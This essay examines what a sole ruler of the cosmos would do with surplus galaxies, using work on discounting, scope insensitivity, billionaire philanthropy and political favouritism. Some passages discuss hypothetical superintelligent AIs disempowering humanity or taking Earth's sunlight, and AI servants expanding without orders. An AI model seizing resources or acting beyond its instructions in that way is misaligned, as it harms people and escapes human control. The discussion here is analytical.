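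A scope-insensitive ruler, whose concern barely responds to numbers, could be as uninterested in the surplus as a selfish one, and might not care much who else uses it. Such a ruler may find a disaster that harms a trillion people hardly worse than one that harms a million, and so has less reason to object to settlement than the cautious ruler, who forbids it because of a minute risk of suffering. Scope-insensitivity therefore makes a ruler more likely both to have no use for the galaxies and to let others use them, whether well or badly.

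### Impatience

An impatient ruler with unlimited wants could still leave other galaxies unused, because they are so far away. Economists usually model impatience with a discount rate. At 1% a year, a benefit t years from now is worth e^(−0.01t) times as much as the same benefit today. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the ruler would wait at least 2.5 million years for any benefit from it. The ruler would therefore multiply the value of that benefit by at most e^(−25,000), which has more than 10,000 zeros after the decimal point.

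If a ruler discounts the future exponentially, the larger volume that probes reach later can't make up for the delay. That volume grows at most with the cube of travel time, and exponential discounting eventually outweighs any power of time. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the discounted value of the volume within reach peaks after 300 years and then falls towards zero.

Bostrom replies that the ruler would discount the resources it uses in the future at the same rate as the benefits it gains then. A star system gained in 100 million years is worth almost nothing to the ruler today, but so are the resources for a probe launched shortly before then to claim it. When the time comes, the ruler will have as much reason to send that probe as it has to send one now.

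This works if the probe arrives soon after launch. At half the speed of light, a probe takes 20 years to reach a star ten light years away. If dismantling a planet there takes about as long as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate for Mercury, the ruler waits about 50 years in all. Discounting at 1% a year over that time reduces the star's value by 40%, which hardly matters when the probe takes so few resources. So even this impatient ruler has good reason to spread from star to star across the Milky Way.

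But there are few places to stop between large galaxies. A probe to Andromeda takes at least 2.5 million years to arrive, whenever it launches, so a ruler who discounts at 1% never has a reason to send it. The ruler would fill the Milky Way and stop, having used about one part in 20 billion of the endowment.

By a rough calculation, a ruler who values energy linearly would find it worthwhile to send probes to Andromeda only at a discount rate below about 0.002% a year. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a galaxy of 300 billion stars like the Sun gives off about 2 × 10^24 times as much energy in a year as it takes to launch two fusion-powered probes. The probes would travel at 80% of the speed of light and arrive in about 3.1 million years. Someone who gave events a century from now 99% of the weight of events today would discount at 0.01% a year, which is still far too high. A ruler who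 discounted at 0.0001% a year would be patient enough to keep going from one galaxy to the next.

An immortal ruler might be much more patient than people today, since some ordinary impatience comes from expecting to die. But fear of losing power can also make a ruler impatient. If a ruler expects a 0.01% chance of being overthrown each year, and cares only about what happens during the reign, distant galaxies are worth as little as they are to a ruler who discounts the future at 0.01% a year. Extreme patience can also leave matter idle for a time. Sandberg and colleagues imagine civilisations that sleep until the universe is colder, but those civilisations intend to use the matter later.

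### Diminishing returns and the empty sky

*Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) suggests that advanced civilisations may have no incentive to colonise whole galaxies. This might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations when there has been so much time and space for them to arise. Vallstrom cites research finding that well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and that wealthy nations are often past the point where using more resources adds much to well-being. The same might be true of very old societies and the AIs that succeed them.

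Logarithmic utility does not support this conclusion by itself. Further growth always adds utility, and going from one galaxy to two adds as much as going from one star to two. A civilisation with logarithmic utility stops expanding only when the gain is no longer worth the effort, and Vallstrom's own calculations suggest this effort would be small. Probes weighing a couple of grams and travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could colonise the Milky Way from near its centre in about 500,000 years.

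*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar figures. It estimates that a probe travelling at 1% of the speed of light would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar collectors in space could supply within hours. An advanced civilisation could therefore fill its surroundings with probes using almost none of its resources. If even one such civilisation had existed within reach for long enough, some of its machines should be in or near the solar system.

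Vallstrom suggests that c could also come from a reluctance to expand. Evolution often favours cooperation, and the more an agent has, the less it loses by sharing. Vallstrom therefore expects old societies and advanced AIs to be cooperative, and to want a good reason before doing anything as drastic as taking over a galaxy. With logarithmic utility, even if c were only one billionth per system, expansion would stop at a billion systems, less than 1% of those in the Milky Way.

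The argument can work only if the agent is reluctant to take resources. A cooperative agent has an obvious reason not to take a galaxy that belongs to someone else, but it is less clear why it would leave an empty one alone, since there would be nobody there to cooperate with.

Vallstrom also allows that some projects may not have diminishing returns. AIs that wanted to survive for as long as possible might interfere with star formation to save energy. They might also prefer a few large clusters of galaxies to many small ones, because the expansion of space will eventually cut the clusters off from one another. A ruler with the same desire could still find distant matter useful long after it had every comfort it wanted.

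Armstrong and Sandberg object that a lack of interest in expanding can explain the empty sky only if it is shared by every civilisation and by every group within it that can launch probes. A single religious movement or club of space enthusiasts could be enough to fill the sky with probes. This is a serious problem for Vallstrom's explanation of the Fermi paradox, but not for the claim that one ruler might leave the galaxies alone, because only the ruler's wants matter if the ruler can stop everyone else's probes. The empty sky is also weak evidence about what such a ruler would want, since there may be no other civilisations nearby.

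## What does human behaviour suggest about how wants grow with wealth?

Nobody has ever controlled a galaxy, so evidence about a ruler's wants must come from people with much less. It suggests that different wants grow at very different rates. Concern for strangers or wildlife rises slowly with the numbers at stake. Even the richest people seem to keep wanting more wealth and status, and political leaders favour the places they come from. A ruler who cared little about numbers could leave most galaxies unused, one with a boundless desire for wealth would claim them, and one driven by favouritism could do either.

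### Paying for more birds

The best-known experiment on scope insensitivity came after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected a claim based on contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay to prevent some harm, and it funded a test of the method. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, gave questionnaires to 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. The questionnaires described waterfowl that die when they land on ponds of waste oil, and asked how much people would pay, through higher prices, to cover the ponds with nets. Depending on the version, the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

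The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The average was a tenth higher for saving a hundred times as many birds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Given the spread of the answers, the true difference in average offers between the smallest and largest programmes could be anywhere from about −$21 to +$37. People may therefore have been willing to pay up to one and a half times as much for the larger programme, but nothing in the data suggests they would pay a hundred times as much.

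Desvousges and colleagues concluded that such surveys were too unreliable for setting damages. This suited Exxon, although the researchers say the company did not pressure them over their choice of questions. They also excluded about 29% of the answers. Most of these came from people who named no figure or offered nothing because they objected to the question, and some were improbably large.

The economist Richard Carson, who had worked on Alaska's own survey of the damage, thought the problem lay with this survey and a few others like it. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, Carson (1997) objected that people filling in a form at a mall have little reason to concentrate. The forms also described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so anyone who thought in percentages was comparing three small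 amounts. When Carson reanalysed the answers without the highest and lowest 10%, people said they would pay more to save a larger share of the birds.

Schkade and Payne, also funded by Exxon, asked 87 people the same questions and had them talk through their reasoning with an interviewer present. Carson found that a few very large answers had hidden a pattern in these results too.

| Birds saved each year | Average offer, Desvousges and colleagues | Average offer, Schkade and Payne | The same, without the two largest answers |
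|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | $84 | $54 |
| 20,000 | $78 | $62 | $62 |
| 200,000 | $88 | $122 | $88 |

Carson's preferred analysis of the interviews implies that people would pay about twice as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

Carson also listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups of people valued different amounts of something, and the group valuing the larger amount offered significantly more. Some respondents paid attention to detail. Californians asked about raising the water level of Mono Lake in three steps valued the second step more than the first, but the third much less, because it would topple many of the rock towers for which the lake is famous.

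Later work fits a middle position. Ojea and Loureiro (2011), in *Identifying the scope effect on a meta-analysis of biodiversity valuation studies*, found that people generally offer to pay more to protect more, though the result depends on how researchers measure the amount protected. Faria Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway. At first, only the offers for a very large spill and a small one differed significantly. The effect of size became clearer once the researchers allowed for people's doubts that the plan would work and for each further reduction in damage mattering less than the one before.

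Carson's defence gives only limited support to linear wants, because it requires only that people pay more for a larger amount of a good. Carson notes that economic theory doesn't determine how much more. In one of the surveys on the list, people offered an average of $29 to protect a single wilderness area and $79 to protect all 57, which had about ten times as much land. Their offers rose with the amount of land, but less than threefold.

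These results can be turned into rough utility functions. If offers grow as a power of the amount protected, the wilderness answers imply an exponent of about 0.44, close to a square root, and the original bird averages imply about 0.02. Suppose a ruler's utility followed one of these curves, and each extra star system required giving up a millionth of the utility that the first one provided. The ruler would stop at about 13 billion systems with the wilderness exponent and about 25,000 with the bird exponent. Both are tiny shares of the endowment, but with either exponent the ruler would never stop if expansion required no sacrifice.

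Household budgets make even this comparison doubtful. A family that valued 200,000 birds a hundred times as much as 2,000 might not have $8,000 to spare, so its offer would depend on its rent and grocery bills as well as on how much it valued the birds. A ruler with a surplus doesn't have to choose between saving birds and paying for necessities.

### Feelings and numbers

Research on charitable giving suggests why concern grows so slowly. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* likens emotion to an on/off switch that responds to images and stories but hardly to numbers. In an experiment described in *Frozen by stress*, the psychologists Hsee and Rottenstreich found that people offered similar sums to save one panda or four when the researchers presented the pandas in an emotionally vivid way.

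Compassion may even fall as the number of people in danger rises. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) measured people's feelings through self-reports and bodily reactions, and found that sympathy could begin to decline with the second endangered life. Describing several people as a single unit reversed the decline. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk*, Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler (2026) reported weaker brain responses to larger numbers of lives at risk and to lives lost in foreign countries, so their study is evidence of parochial concern as well as insensitivity to numbers.

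Concern doesn't always decline as the number of victims grows. *The elusive power of the individual victim* found, contrary to its hypothesis, that appeals about one person worked no better than appeals about many. But an appeal that works equally well for one victim and for many is still a sign of scope-insensitivity. Whether concern falls or merely stays flat as numbers grow remains in dispute.

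A ruler who went by feeling might therefore be content once the people they could see were happy. But these experiments concern people in danger, whereas a ruler deciding whether to settle another galaxy would be choosing whether to create new people. Someone could easily be moved by people in danger and indifferent to creating new ones, or the other way round.

### Judging very large futures

Psychologists have asked more directly how much people value the future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people rank them in that order, from best to worst. The step from nobody dying to 80% dying is the worse one if mainly the deaths matter, but the step from 80% to everyone is worse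 if mainly the future matters, because the remaining 20% could have rebuilt.

Among British participants who ranked the outcomes as expected, only 23% thought the second step was worse. The share rose to 50% when the researchers reminded people that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and go on to a long future. It reached 77% when they described that future as better than today in every conceivable way, without wars, crime or depression.

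| Participants | No prompt | Reminded of the long-term future | Told the future would be a utopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| American public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | Not asked | 77% |

British and American participants who did better on a test of careful reasoning were also more likely to call extinction uniquely bad. Many people therefore care about the distant future once someone points it out, and a ruler with AI advisers would presumably hear about it.

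But the study gives little evidence about whether people would mind leaving galaxies empty. The utopia it described was very long and very happy, but not necessarily large, so common-sense utopia would fit the description. Someone could regard the loss of that future as the worst thing imaginable and still not want it repeated 10^22 times.

An experiment by the economist Dean Spears addresses the question more directly. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that Spears asked people to rank populations of 10 billion or "many more", with lives that were bad, good or excellent. When lives were excellent in both populations, 46% thought the larger one was better. This suggests that valuing size is not limited to a few philosophers. But just over half saw no improvement in having many more people with excellent lives, even when it required no sacrifice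 from anyone.

Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, people thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one, which contradicts the common philosophical view that adding happy people is neutral. They also preferred populations with more total happiness and with more average happiness. A ruler who cared about total happiness could always increase it by settling another galaxy, while one who cared only about the average could stop at a single small town once everyone there was as happy as possible.

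People considered average welfare even in some odd cases. They judged it better to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable than everyone else. When prompted to reflect, they more strongly preferred higher total welfare. This shift is the best evidence in this literature that a thoughtful ruler might find a use for more galaxies, but the participants reflected for only a few minutes in an online study and weren't deciding what to do with galaxies.

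People can also agree that something is enormously valuable without putting it first. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample had to rank eight issues, reducing extinction risk came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

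To make the scale of extinction more vivid, Coleman and colleagues then asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority, before asking them the same question about extinction. The comparison lowered the median answer for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants gave extinction no significantly higher priority over healthcare, education and other current issues than people who had not seen the comparison. A short course in multiplying the probability of an outcome by its value didn't change priorities either, so people can apparently accept an argument about scale without changing what they want.

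Everyday behaviour may be better evidence than any questionnaire. In comments on the online forum LessWrong, the writer Matthew Barnett argues that nearly every available measure suggests the public doesn't care strongly about the distant future. People discount the future in their own finances, birth rates are falling around the world, and almost all political debate concerns people who are alive now. Climate change is an exception, but people have usually chosen cheap fuel over limiting it. However, these are all choices between the future and something people want today. Raising a child takes up years of a parent's life, while a ruler could have machines settle another galaxy without giving it any further thought.

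### What the very rich do with their money

Billionaires come closer than anyone else alive to having met all their ordinary wants. Forethought describes a hopeful argument that they, and a ruler, would spend a growing share of their wealth on others as they got richer. Most people have some selfish wants, which are quickly satiated, and some altruistic ones, which aren't, so with enough wealth even a weak altruistic preference would account for nearly all their spending.

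A simple case shows how strong this prediction is. Suppose someone gets logarithmic utility from personal spending and values every dollar they give away the same. They will spend on themselves until another dollar of spending is worth no more to them than a dollar given away, then give away the rest. If they reach that point at $10 million a year, someone earning 5% a year on a $1 billion fortune gives away 80% of their $50 million income. With a $10 billion fortune, they give away 98%.

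In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires donate about 6% of what they could give each year without reducing their wealth. They have around $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return after inflation, and they donate roughly $50 billion. Forethought adds that wealth and the proportion people give are barely correlated today, and that the correlation might be negative within rich countries. MacAskill writes in his summary of the essay that the middle class give away almost as large a fraction of their wealth as billionaires do.

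The 6% figure is rough. If billionaires earned 10% instead of 5%, they would be giving away about 3% of their returns. If they earned 5% but their donations were actually $100 billion, the share would be 12.5%. Both are far below 80%. A larger problem is that annual donations leave out money people intend to give later. Many billionaires have promised to give away most of their fortunes eventually, some of them in their wills, and someone who expects to invest well might do more good by waiting.

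An average also doesn't show how giving varies among billionaires. The same 6% could come from every billionaire giving a little or from about one in 17 giving everything. The difference matters a great deal when forecasting what a single ruler would do. If every billionaire gives a little, almost any of them in charge of the cosmos would devote a small share of it to others, whereas if a few give everything, most would devote none of it and a few would devote all of it.

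The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor do. Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, found that American households in the bottom fifth by income saved less than 5% of it, while those in the top 5% saved more than 40%. The standard explanation is that people save to spend later, usually in retirement, or to leave money to their children. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argued that future spending by the rich or their heirs cannot explain how the richest households save. According to Carroll, the simplest model that fits is one in which they value wealth for its own sake, or for things that come with unspent wealth, such as power and status.

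If that is right, some people's desire for wealth keeps rising long after they have every comfort money can buy. This is the strongest evidence in this section that a ruler's wants would not be limited. Forethought imagines a ruler who collects galaxies the way other people collect stamps. Such a ruler would claim everything, but might be satisfied with owning the galaxies and never use them.

But only one of Carroll's motives, the desire for wealth as an end in itself, would clearly survive if there were only one rich person left. Status depends on comparison. A billionaire may want another $10 billion because a rival has it, but a ruler who already owns everything has no rival to overtake. Power over other people is also complete once nobody can resist. A desire that looks endless among three thousand competitors could therefore be satisfied in a sole ruler.

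Large savings could also be a sign of limited wants. Someone with $100 billion and a 5% return has to spend nearly $14 million a day to keep the fortune from growing. If they run out of things they want, the rest accumulates anyway. Much of a founder's fortune is also stock in their own company, and selling it to fund something else would mean giving up control. Data on saving can't distinguish a person who always wants more from one who has stopped wanting things, which is the distinction that matters for predicting what they would do with the surplus.

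### Where rulers direct resources

The behaviour of political leaders is a better guide in one respect, because they spend other people's resources, so generosity does not make them personally poorer. Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire for more than thirty years, built palaces in his remote ancestral town of Gbadolite, along with an airport that could take Concorde.

Hodler and Raschky (2014), in *Regional Favoritism*, looked for the same tendency in 38,427 regions of 126 countries between 1992 and 2009. They used satellite images of light at night as a measure of economic activity, and compared each region with itself over time to account for some regions always being richer. A leader's birth region became about 4% brighter while the leader held power, which corresponds to roughly 1% more economic output. The effect was strongest in countries with weak political institutions and poorly educated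 citizens.

In *The Value of Democracy*, Burgess and colleagues (2015) studied road building in Kenya from 1963 to 2011. Districts that shared the president's ethnicity received twice as much spending on roads as other districts and five times the length of new paved road. This favouritism disappeared during periods of democracy.

These findings support the view that rulers have parochial aims, and they suggest that rulers act on them more when fewer people can object. They are much weaker evidence on whether the aims are limited. Wanting a new road or a brighter town is a limited want, and no known leader has tried to fill the countryside with as many fellow villagers as it could hold. But no leader has had the means to do so, and each had to consider competing claims from across the country.

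Favouritism may also be a way of staying in power. *African Leaders and the Geography of China's Foreign Assistance* (Dreher et al., 2019) found that the birth regions of African leaders received much more Chinese aid while those leaders were in office, mainly before closely contested elections. If much of the favouritism in the satellite data is also meant to win support, a ruler whose robot soldiers make support unnecessary might show less of it, and whatever remained would reflect what the ruler actually cared about. A separate difficulty is that people who gain that much power may not resemble other leaders, or people in general.

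### From a few thousand birds to 10^22 stars

The bird surveys cover a hundredfold range, and someone with $100 billion has a million times as much as someone with $100,000. A ruler who went from one star to the whole endowment would have 10^22 times as much, and extrapolating that far depends far more on the choice of curve than on the data.

Carson's reanalysis fits a straight line to the Atlanta answers. On that line, people offer about $47 plus $8.48 for each 1% of the bird population saved, or $48 for 2,000 birds and $64 for 200,000. A power curve passes through the same two points, and so does a curve that levels off at $65. But the three give very different amounts for 10^20 times as many birds as in the smallest programme. The levelling curve still gives $65, the power curve gives a little under $1,000, and the straight line gives $17 quintillion, which is far more money than exists.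 No survey of shoppers could show which curve is right, because the three are practically the same within the range the shoppers considered.

Wants also change as new things become available. A rich person in 1800 could not have wanted antibiotics or a flight to another continent, so a survey of rich people then would have underestimated how much their descendants would find to buy. Forethought makes this point about selfish spending. Technology that could extend life, intensify pleasure or copy minds might give people more to spend on themselves, even where today's billionaires have run out of things they want.

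The results of surveys about charity also depend heavily on the form of the question. In a second experiment on oil spills, Desvousges and colleagues asked some people to name the most they would pay and asked others whether they would pay a particular sum. Only 3% of the first group named $1,000 or more, but 34% of those asked about $1,000 said yes. Answers that vary this much with the format are poor evidence of settled preferences, especially preferences about galaxies.

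Even an honest and stable answer would concern a different decision from the ruler's. Unlike a donor, a ruler would give up nothing they wanted, would know that nobody else could act, and could think about the matter for a thousand years rather than a minute. Each difference could make the ruler do more for strangers than the donor does. Someone who would pay no more than $25 to save birds, however many there were, might still save the rest if doing so were free.

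## What would a ruler do with the surplus?

A ruler who has every comfort could fill the remaining galaxies without giving anything up, so even slight goodwill might lead the ruler to fill them with happy people, or slight vanity to fill them with monuments. The galaxies stay empty only if the ruler keeps everyone else out and either has no such want or prefers them empty.

### How little goodwill is enough

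According to a hopeful argument about billionaires, even a weakly altruistic person would use nearly all of a large enough fortune for altruistic ends. This applies even more strongly to a ruler with 10^22 stars. On this view, a very selfish ruler can still do enormous good, as long as they are not completely selfish.

Acting on the goodwill would also be easy. A probe already has to carry designs for mines, factories and further probes, so instructions to build homes for happy people would add almost nothing to its load. Those instructions could also be sent later by radio.

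A simple model shows how weak the goodwill can be. Let x be the number of star systems the ruler spends on themselves and g the number spent on other people's happiness, and let the ruler's utility be

u = f(x) + a·g.

Here f can be any of the five curves described earlier, from the hard cap to the straight line. The weight a measures goodwill. It is roughly how much the ruler values one system spent on others, relative to the first system they spend on themselves. The ruler's selfish wants may run out, but each further system spent on others adds as much value as the one before.

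The weight a replaces the earlier sacrifice c. The ruler spends on themselves until one more system would add less than a, then gives the rest to others. Giving starts at x = 1/a with a logarithm and at x = 1/(4a²) with a square root. With a hard cap, any a above zero is enough to make the ruler give. The table shows the results for a = 5 × 10^−12 (five trillionths).

| The ruler's selfish wants | Systems the ruler keeps | What others get |
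|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at ten systems | 10 | All but 1 part in 10^21 |
| Saturating, with k at one system | 26 | All but 1 part in 4 × 10^20 |
| Logarithm | 200 billion | All but 1 part in 50 billion |
| Square root | 10^22 | Nothing |
| Straight line | 10^22 | Nothing |

Five trillionths is very little. A comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online essay about superintelligent AI, puts a trillionth of humanity's resources at about $100 a year. The commenter thinks most societies would spend much more than that on all sorts of aims, including protecting the environment and not killing people they mostly don't care about. A weight in a utility function isn't the same as a share of a budget, but only an unusually cold person would care this little about strangers.

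Even a ruler with square-root wants gives away far more if it has slightly more goodwill. It gives away three quarters of the endowment when its goodwill is ten trillionths, and 99% when it is fifty trillionths. So the hopeful argument holds for every curve in the table except the straight line, provided the goodwill itself has no limit.

That is a demanding condition, since people's concern for strangers seems to grow slowly with the numbers at stake. Suppose the ruler's concern for others is also logarithmic, so that u = ln(1 + x) + a·ln(1 + g), where a is still five trillionths. The ruler then gives others one system for every 200 billion kept, or about 50 billion systems in total, which is a fifth of the Milky Way.

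Goodwill towards people who already exist is especially likely to require only limited resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs with a strong enough advantage over humanity could use a small share of their resources to ensure its survival, and whatever flourishing that share allowed. A trillionth of the cosmic endowment would be ten billion star systems, more than one for every person alive. But a ruler who only wanted today's people to do well would need far less. This ruler could be perfectly kind and still have no use for other stars, because a protected reserve around the Sun would be enough.

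Great wealth also doesn't create goodwill where there is none. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against the idea that superintelligent AIs would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth gets about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he won't send it to someone unless he wants to. In the model, this is the case where a is zero, and the ruler gives nothing however large the endowment.

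The comparison is a little unfair to a ruler with limited wants, though. Arnault can spend the $77 on something else, and Yudkowsky's AIs have other uses for the sunlight. A ruler whose wants are all met has no use for another galaxy, so almost any reason to give it away would be enough.

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, gives a different reason to expect altruism to prevail. Altruists tend to be patient. Patient investors end up with more of the world's wealth, and people who care about the distant future put more effort into shaping it. Over a thousand years, influence should pass to people who care what happens in a thousand years, while wishes about one's own near future fade away. Christiano expected the remaining long-term values to be mostly moral. By Christiano's own standards, a compromise among these values might be ten times worse than Christiano's values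 alone, but probably not a thousand times worse. Christiano also thought altruists would probably produce most of the value in the world even with 1% of its resources.

The argument from patience applies poorly to a sole ruler. Patient people gain influence over time because their resources grow faster than those of impatient people, but a ruler who already controls everything has no competitors. Forethought also points out that selection for patience has no time to work if someone settles the major decisions early, and that very patient people can be selfish or devoted to a mistaken ideology.

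Christiano's figure of 1% may well be right. Altruists with 1% of the resources would produce most of the value if they got more than 99 times as much value from each star as everyone else did. That is plausible if everyone else mostly runs machines that feel nothing. But a ruler who gave 1% of the resources to perfect altruists and used the rest to run such machines would still forgo 99% of the attainable value.

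### The want that grows fastest takes the most

Forethought accepts the economics of the hopeful argument and concludes more broadly that if someone deliberately decides how to use the cosmos, most of it will go to whichever of their wants has the slowest diminishing returns. That want may have nothing to do with other people, since the model works just as well if g is the number of shrines to the ruler.

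Consider a ruler who has both kinds of want, with utility

u = f(x) + a·g + b·s,

where s is the number of systems the ruler devotes to shrines. Once the ruler is comfortable, each further system adds a if it goes to people and b if it goes to shrines, and this stays true at every scale. The stronger want therefore takes everything. With a at five trillionths and b at six, the ruler fills the cosmos with shrines and gives other people nothing, although the two wants are almost equally strong.

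This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on very weak goodwill. A real person has many faint preferences, including tastes in architecture, old grudges and loyalty to a home town. The problem arises if just one of them is boundless and slightly stronger than the person's goodwill. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if training leaves an AI with a hundred different wants, it could probably always use more energy to satisfy at least one of them a little better. Some wants may even have increasing returns, as Forethought allows. For example, a collector might care more about the last item in a set than about the first.

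The ruler could still largely satisfy goodwill if the same matter can also serve vanity. In Forethought's example, people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might agree on a society that is both blissful and wise. The ruler could similarly build shrines for happy people to live in. If the ruler values a plain shrine at a and a purpose-built home at b, an inhabited shrine that serves each purpose 90% as well is worth 0.9(a + b). That is more than a plain shrine is worth as long as goodwill is more than a ninth as strong as vanity.

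But if the combination achieved less than half of what the ruler could get for each want by pursuing it alone, the ruler would always do better to pursue only the stronger want. Forethought expects good combinations to be rare among boundless wants, because the most efficient way to satisfy each one is probably very specific.

### What boundless wants are worth

The most natural unlimited want may be to go on living. A human body runs on about 100 watts, a figure Yudkowsky also uses. At the 5.7% efficiency that Ord gives for matter falling into a black hole, a star like the Sun could power one body for about 3 × 10^36 years. Ten stars would last ten times as long, though nobody knows whether matter will survive that long. So a ruler who wanted the longest possible life would have a use for every star within reach. For most of that time, nearly all of the endowment would be stored fuel, which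 might be hard to tell from an unused universe.

How bad this would be depends on why more lives are better. If only the total number of happy years matters, it makes no difference that one person lives them all, since the same fuel would give a crowd of similar people the same total. If it matters that there are many different people, with different loves and projects, the ruler has given up almost all the value the surplus could have produced.

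A ruler who wants endless blissful copies of themselves presents the same difficulty. Forethought describes two assumptions under which this sort of selfishness could turn out well. One is that only total well-being matters. The other is that goodness is a quality of experiences themselves, which people tend to recognise once they have felt it. Selfish people would then discover the best experiences and try to have as many as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in both assumptions but are not confident in either.

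Even if both are true, the best experiences may be too alien for the ruler to have, just as a bat couldn't find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Copies that remained recognisably the ruler might never have them, and the ruler would have no selfish reason to create other beings who could.

Selfish projects can also fill the cosmos with people who are not especially happy. Forethought mentions digital servants, whom a ruler might create even if their lives were barely worth living, or worse. Christiano's essay argues more generally that self-interest doesn't lead anyone to create as many people as possible, or to make sure the people they create enjoy their lives. A ruler who wanted ever more admirers would at least create a large population, but wouldn't need those admirers to be happy.

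Some value might arise by accident, because almost any large project involves gaining knowledge, spreading life or building remarkable things. Forethought doubts that these by-products would come close to the best possible future, much as someone who only wants to be well read ends up with far fewer books than someone who wants books for their own sake.

A ruler who collects galaxies the way people collect stamps would need only a guard in each one. The collector would still refuse to give any away, because a galaxy that belongs to somebody else is no longer in the collection. This ruler would leave the universe as empty as a ruler with no interest in it would, despite wanting an unlimited number of galaxies.

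Wants that depend on status are harder to predict, because a sole ruler has no rival left to overtake. Forethought imagines someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has, and another civilisation might be such a rival. Without one, the ruler can outrank only their own subjects, either by building more than they do or by making sure they never have much. The second takes less effort if nobody can resist, so a ruler who craves status could just as easily leave the universe empty as fill it.

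Boundless wants can be unselfish. A ruler who wants as many people as possible to worship a particular god has a use for every star. On a linear view, the value of that outcome depends mostly on how good the worshippers' lives are. A galaxy of monasteries with contented monks could be much better than a galaxy of shrines, even if the creed is false and the monasteries are far from the best use of the matter.

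Superintelligent advice might not change such a ruler's mind. Forethought expects some people to let their AI advisers reason only within limits, for example by taking a religion or environmentalism as given. Politicians already choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice. Other people may not care what they would conclude after long reflection. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even while suspecting that years of moral philosophy would convince them to spend the money on strangers.

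### How selfish would the spending be?

Ryan Greenblatt and Matthew Barnett have argued about this more than once. Greenblatt guesses that about half of humanity's resources would go to selfish ends, estimates that a simple extrapolation from today's billionaires would give about 90%, and doubts that the figure could be as high as 99.9%.

Barnett expects people who can control advanced AI to use it mainly to increase their own consumption, just as they now spend most of their income on themselves, their families and their friends. People today are much richer than their ancestors, but he sees no obvious sign that they give a larger share of their income to charity. He also thinks it is very unclear whether selfish wants can ever be satisfied.

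If Barnett is right about the past, that is some evidence against the first model in this section. With logarithmic selfishness and linear goodwill, the share that people give away should have risen sharply as they grew richer. If selfishness and goodwill had the same diminishing returns, the share would have stayed the same. For example, someone with utility ln(x) + b·ln(g) gives away b/(1 + b) of what they have, however much that is. If b is a ninth, they give away 10% of a small salary, and as ruler of the cosmos they would give away 10% of that, or two billion galaxies.

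However, incomes have grown very little so far compared with the step to 10^22 stars, so goodwill too weak to notice at today's incomes could dominate a ruler's choices much later. In the first model, for example, a ruler with logarithmic wants and goodwill of five trillionths gives nothing until they have most of a galaxy.

Barnett would rather have a 99% chance of controlling 1% of the universe than a 10% chance of controlling 90% of it, although the second gamble offers about nine times as much on average. If utility grows as a power of resources, this preference makes sense only if the exponent is below about 0.51, which is close to a square root. A ruler with selfish wants of that shape and linear goodwill of just ten trillionths would use three quarters of the endowment unselfishly. So if other people feel the way Barnett does about such gambles, they would use most of the endowment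 selfishly only if their goodwill were extraordinarily weak or also limited. The inference is loose, since people may dislike gambling with the universe for reasons unrelated to how much of it they want.

Both estimates concern humanity as a whole, and a single ruler may be much less likely to keep an intermediate share. With square-root selfishness and linear goodwill, a ruler keeps between 10% and 90% of the endowment only if a is between about 5 and 16 trillionths. Rulers with a lower a keep everything or nearly everything, and those with a higher a give nearly everything away. An expected share of one half could therefore mean that a single ruler is about equally likely to do either, whereas a world with billions of owners might come close to the average.

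Neither Greenblatt nor Barnett predicts empty galaxies. They disagree about who would benefit from the resources. Even if people were 99.9% selfish, some 20 million galaxies would be left for everyone else.

### Why keep everyone else out?

Some rulers might do nothing with the universe. Yudkowsky accepts that some people would turn down the chance to change it in any way, but thinks there are fewer of them than there seem to be. Easygoing people have never been offered the universe, so they have had no reason to form wishes about it. Laziness would do little to prevent expansion. The easiest course for a ruler could be to build tireless AI servants and let them handle everything, and those servants might expand without further orders.

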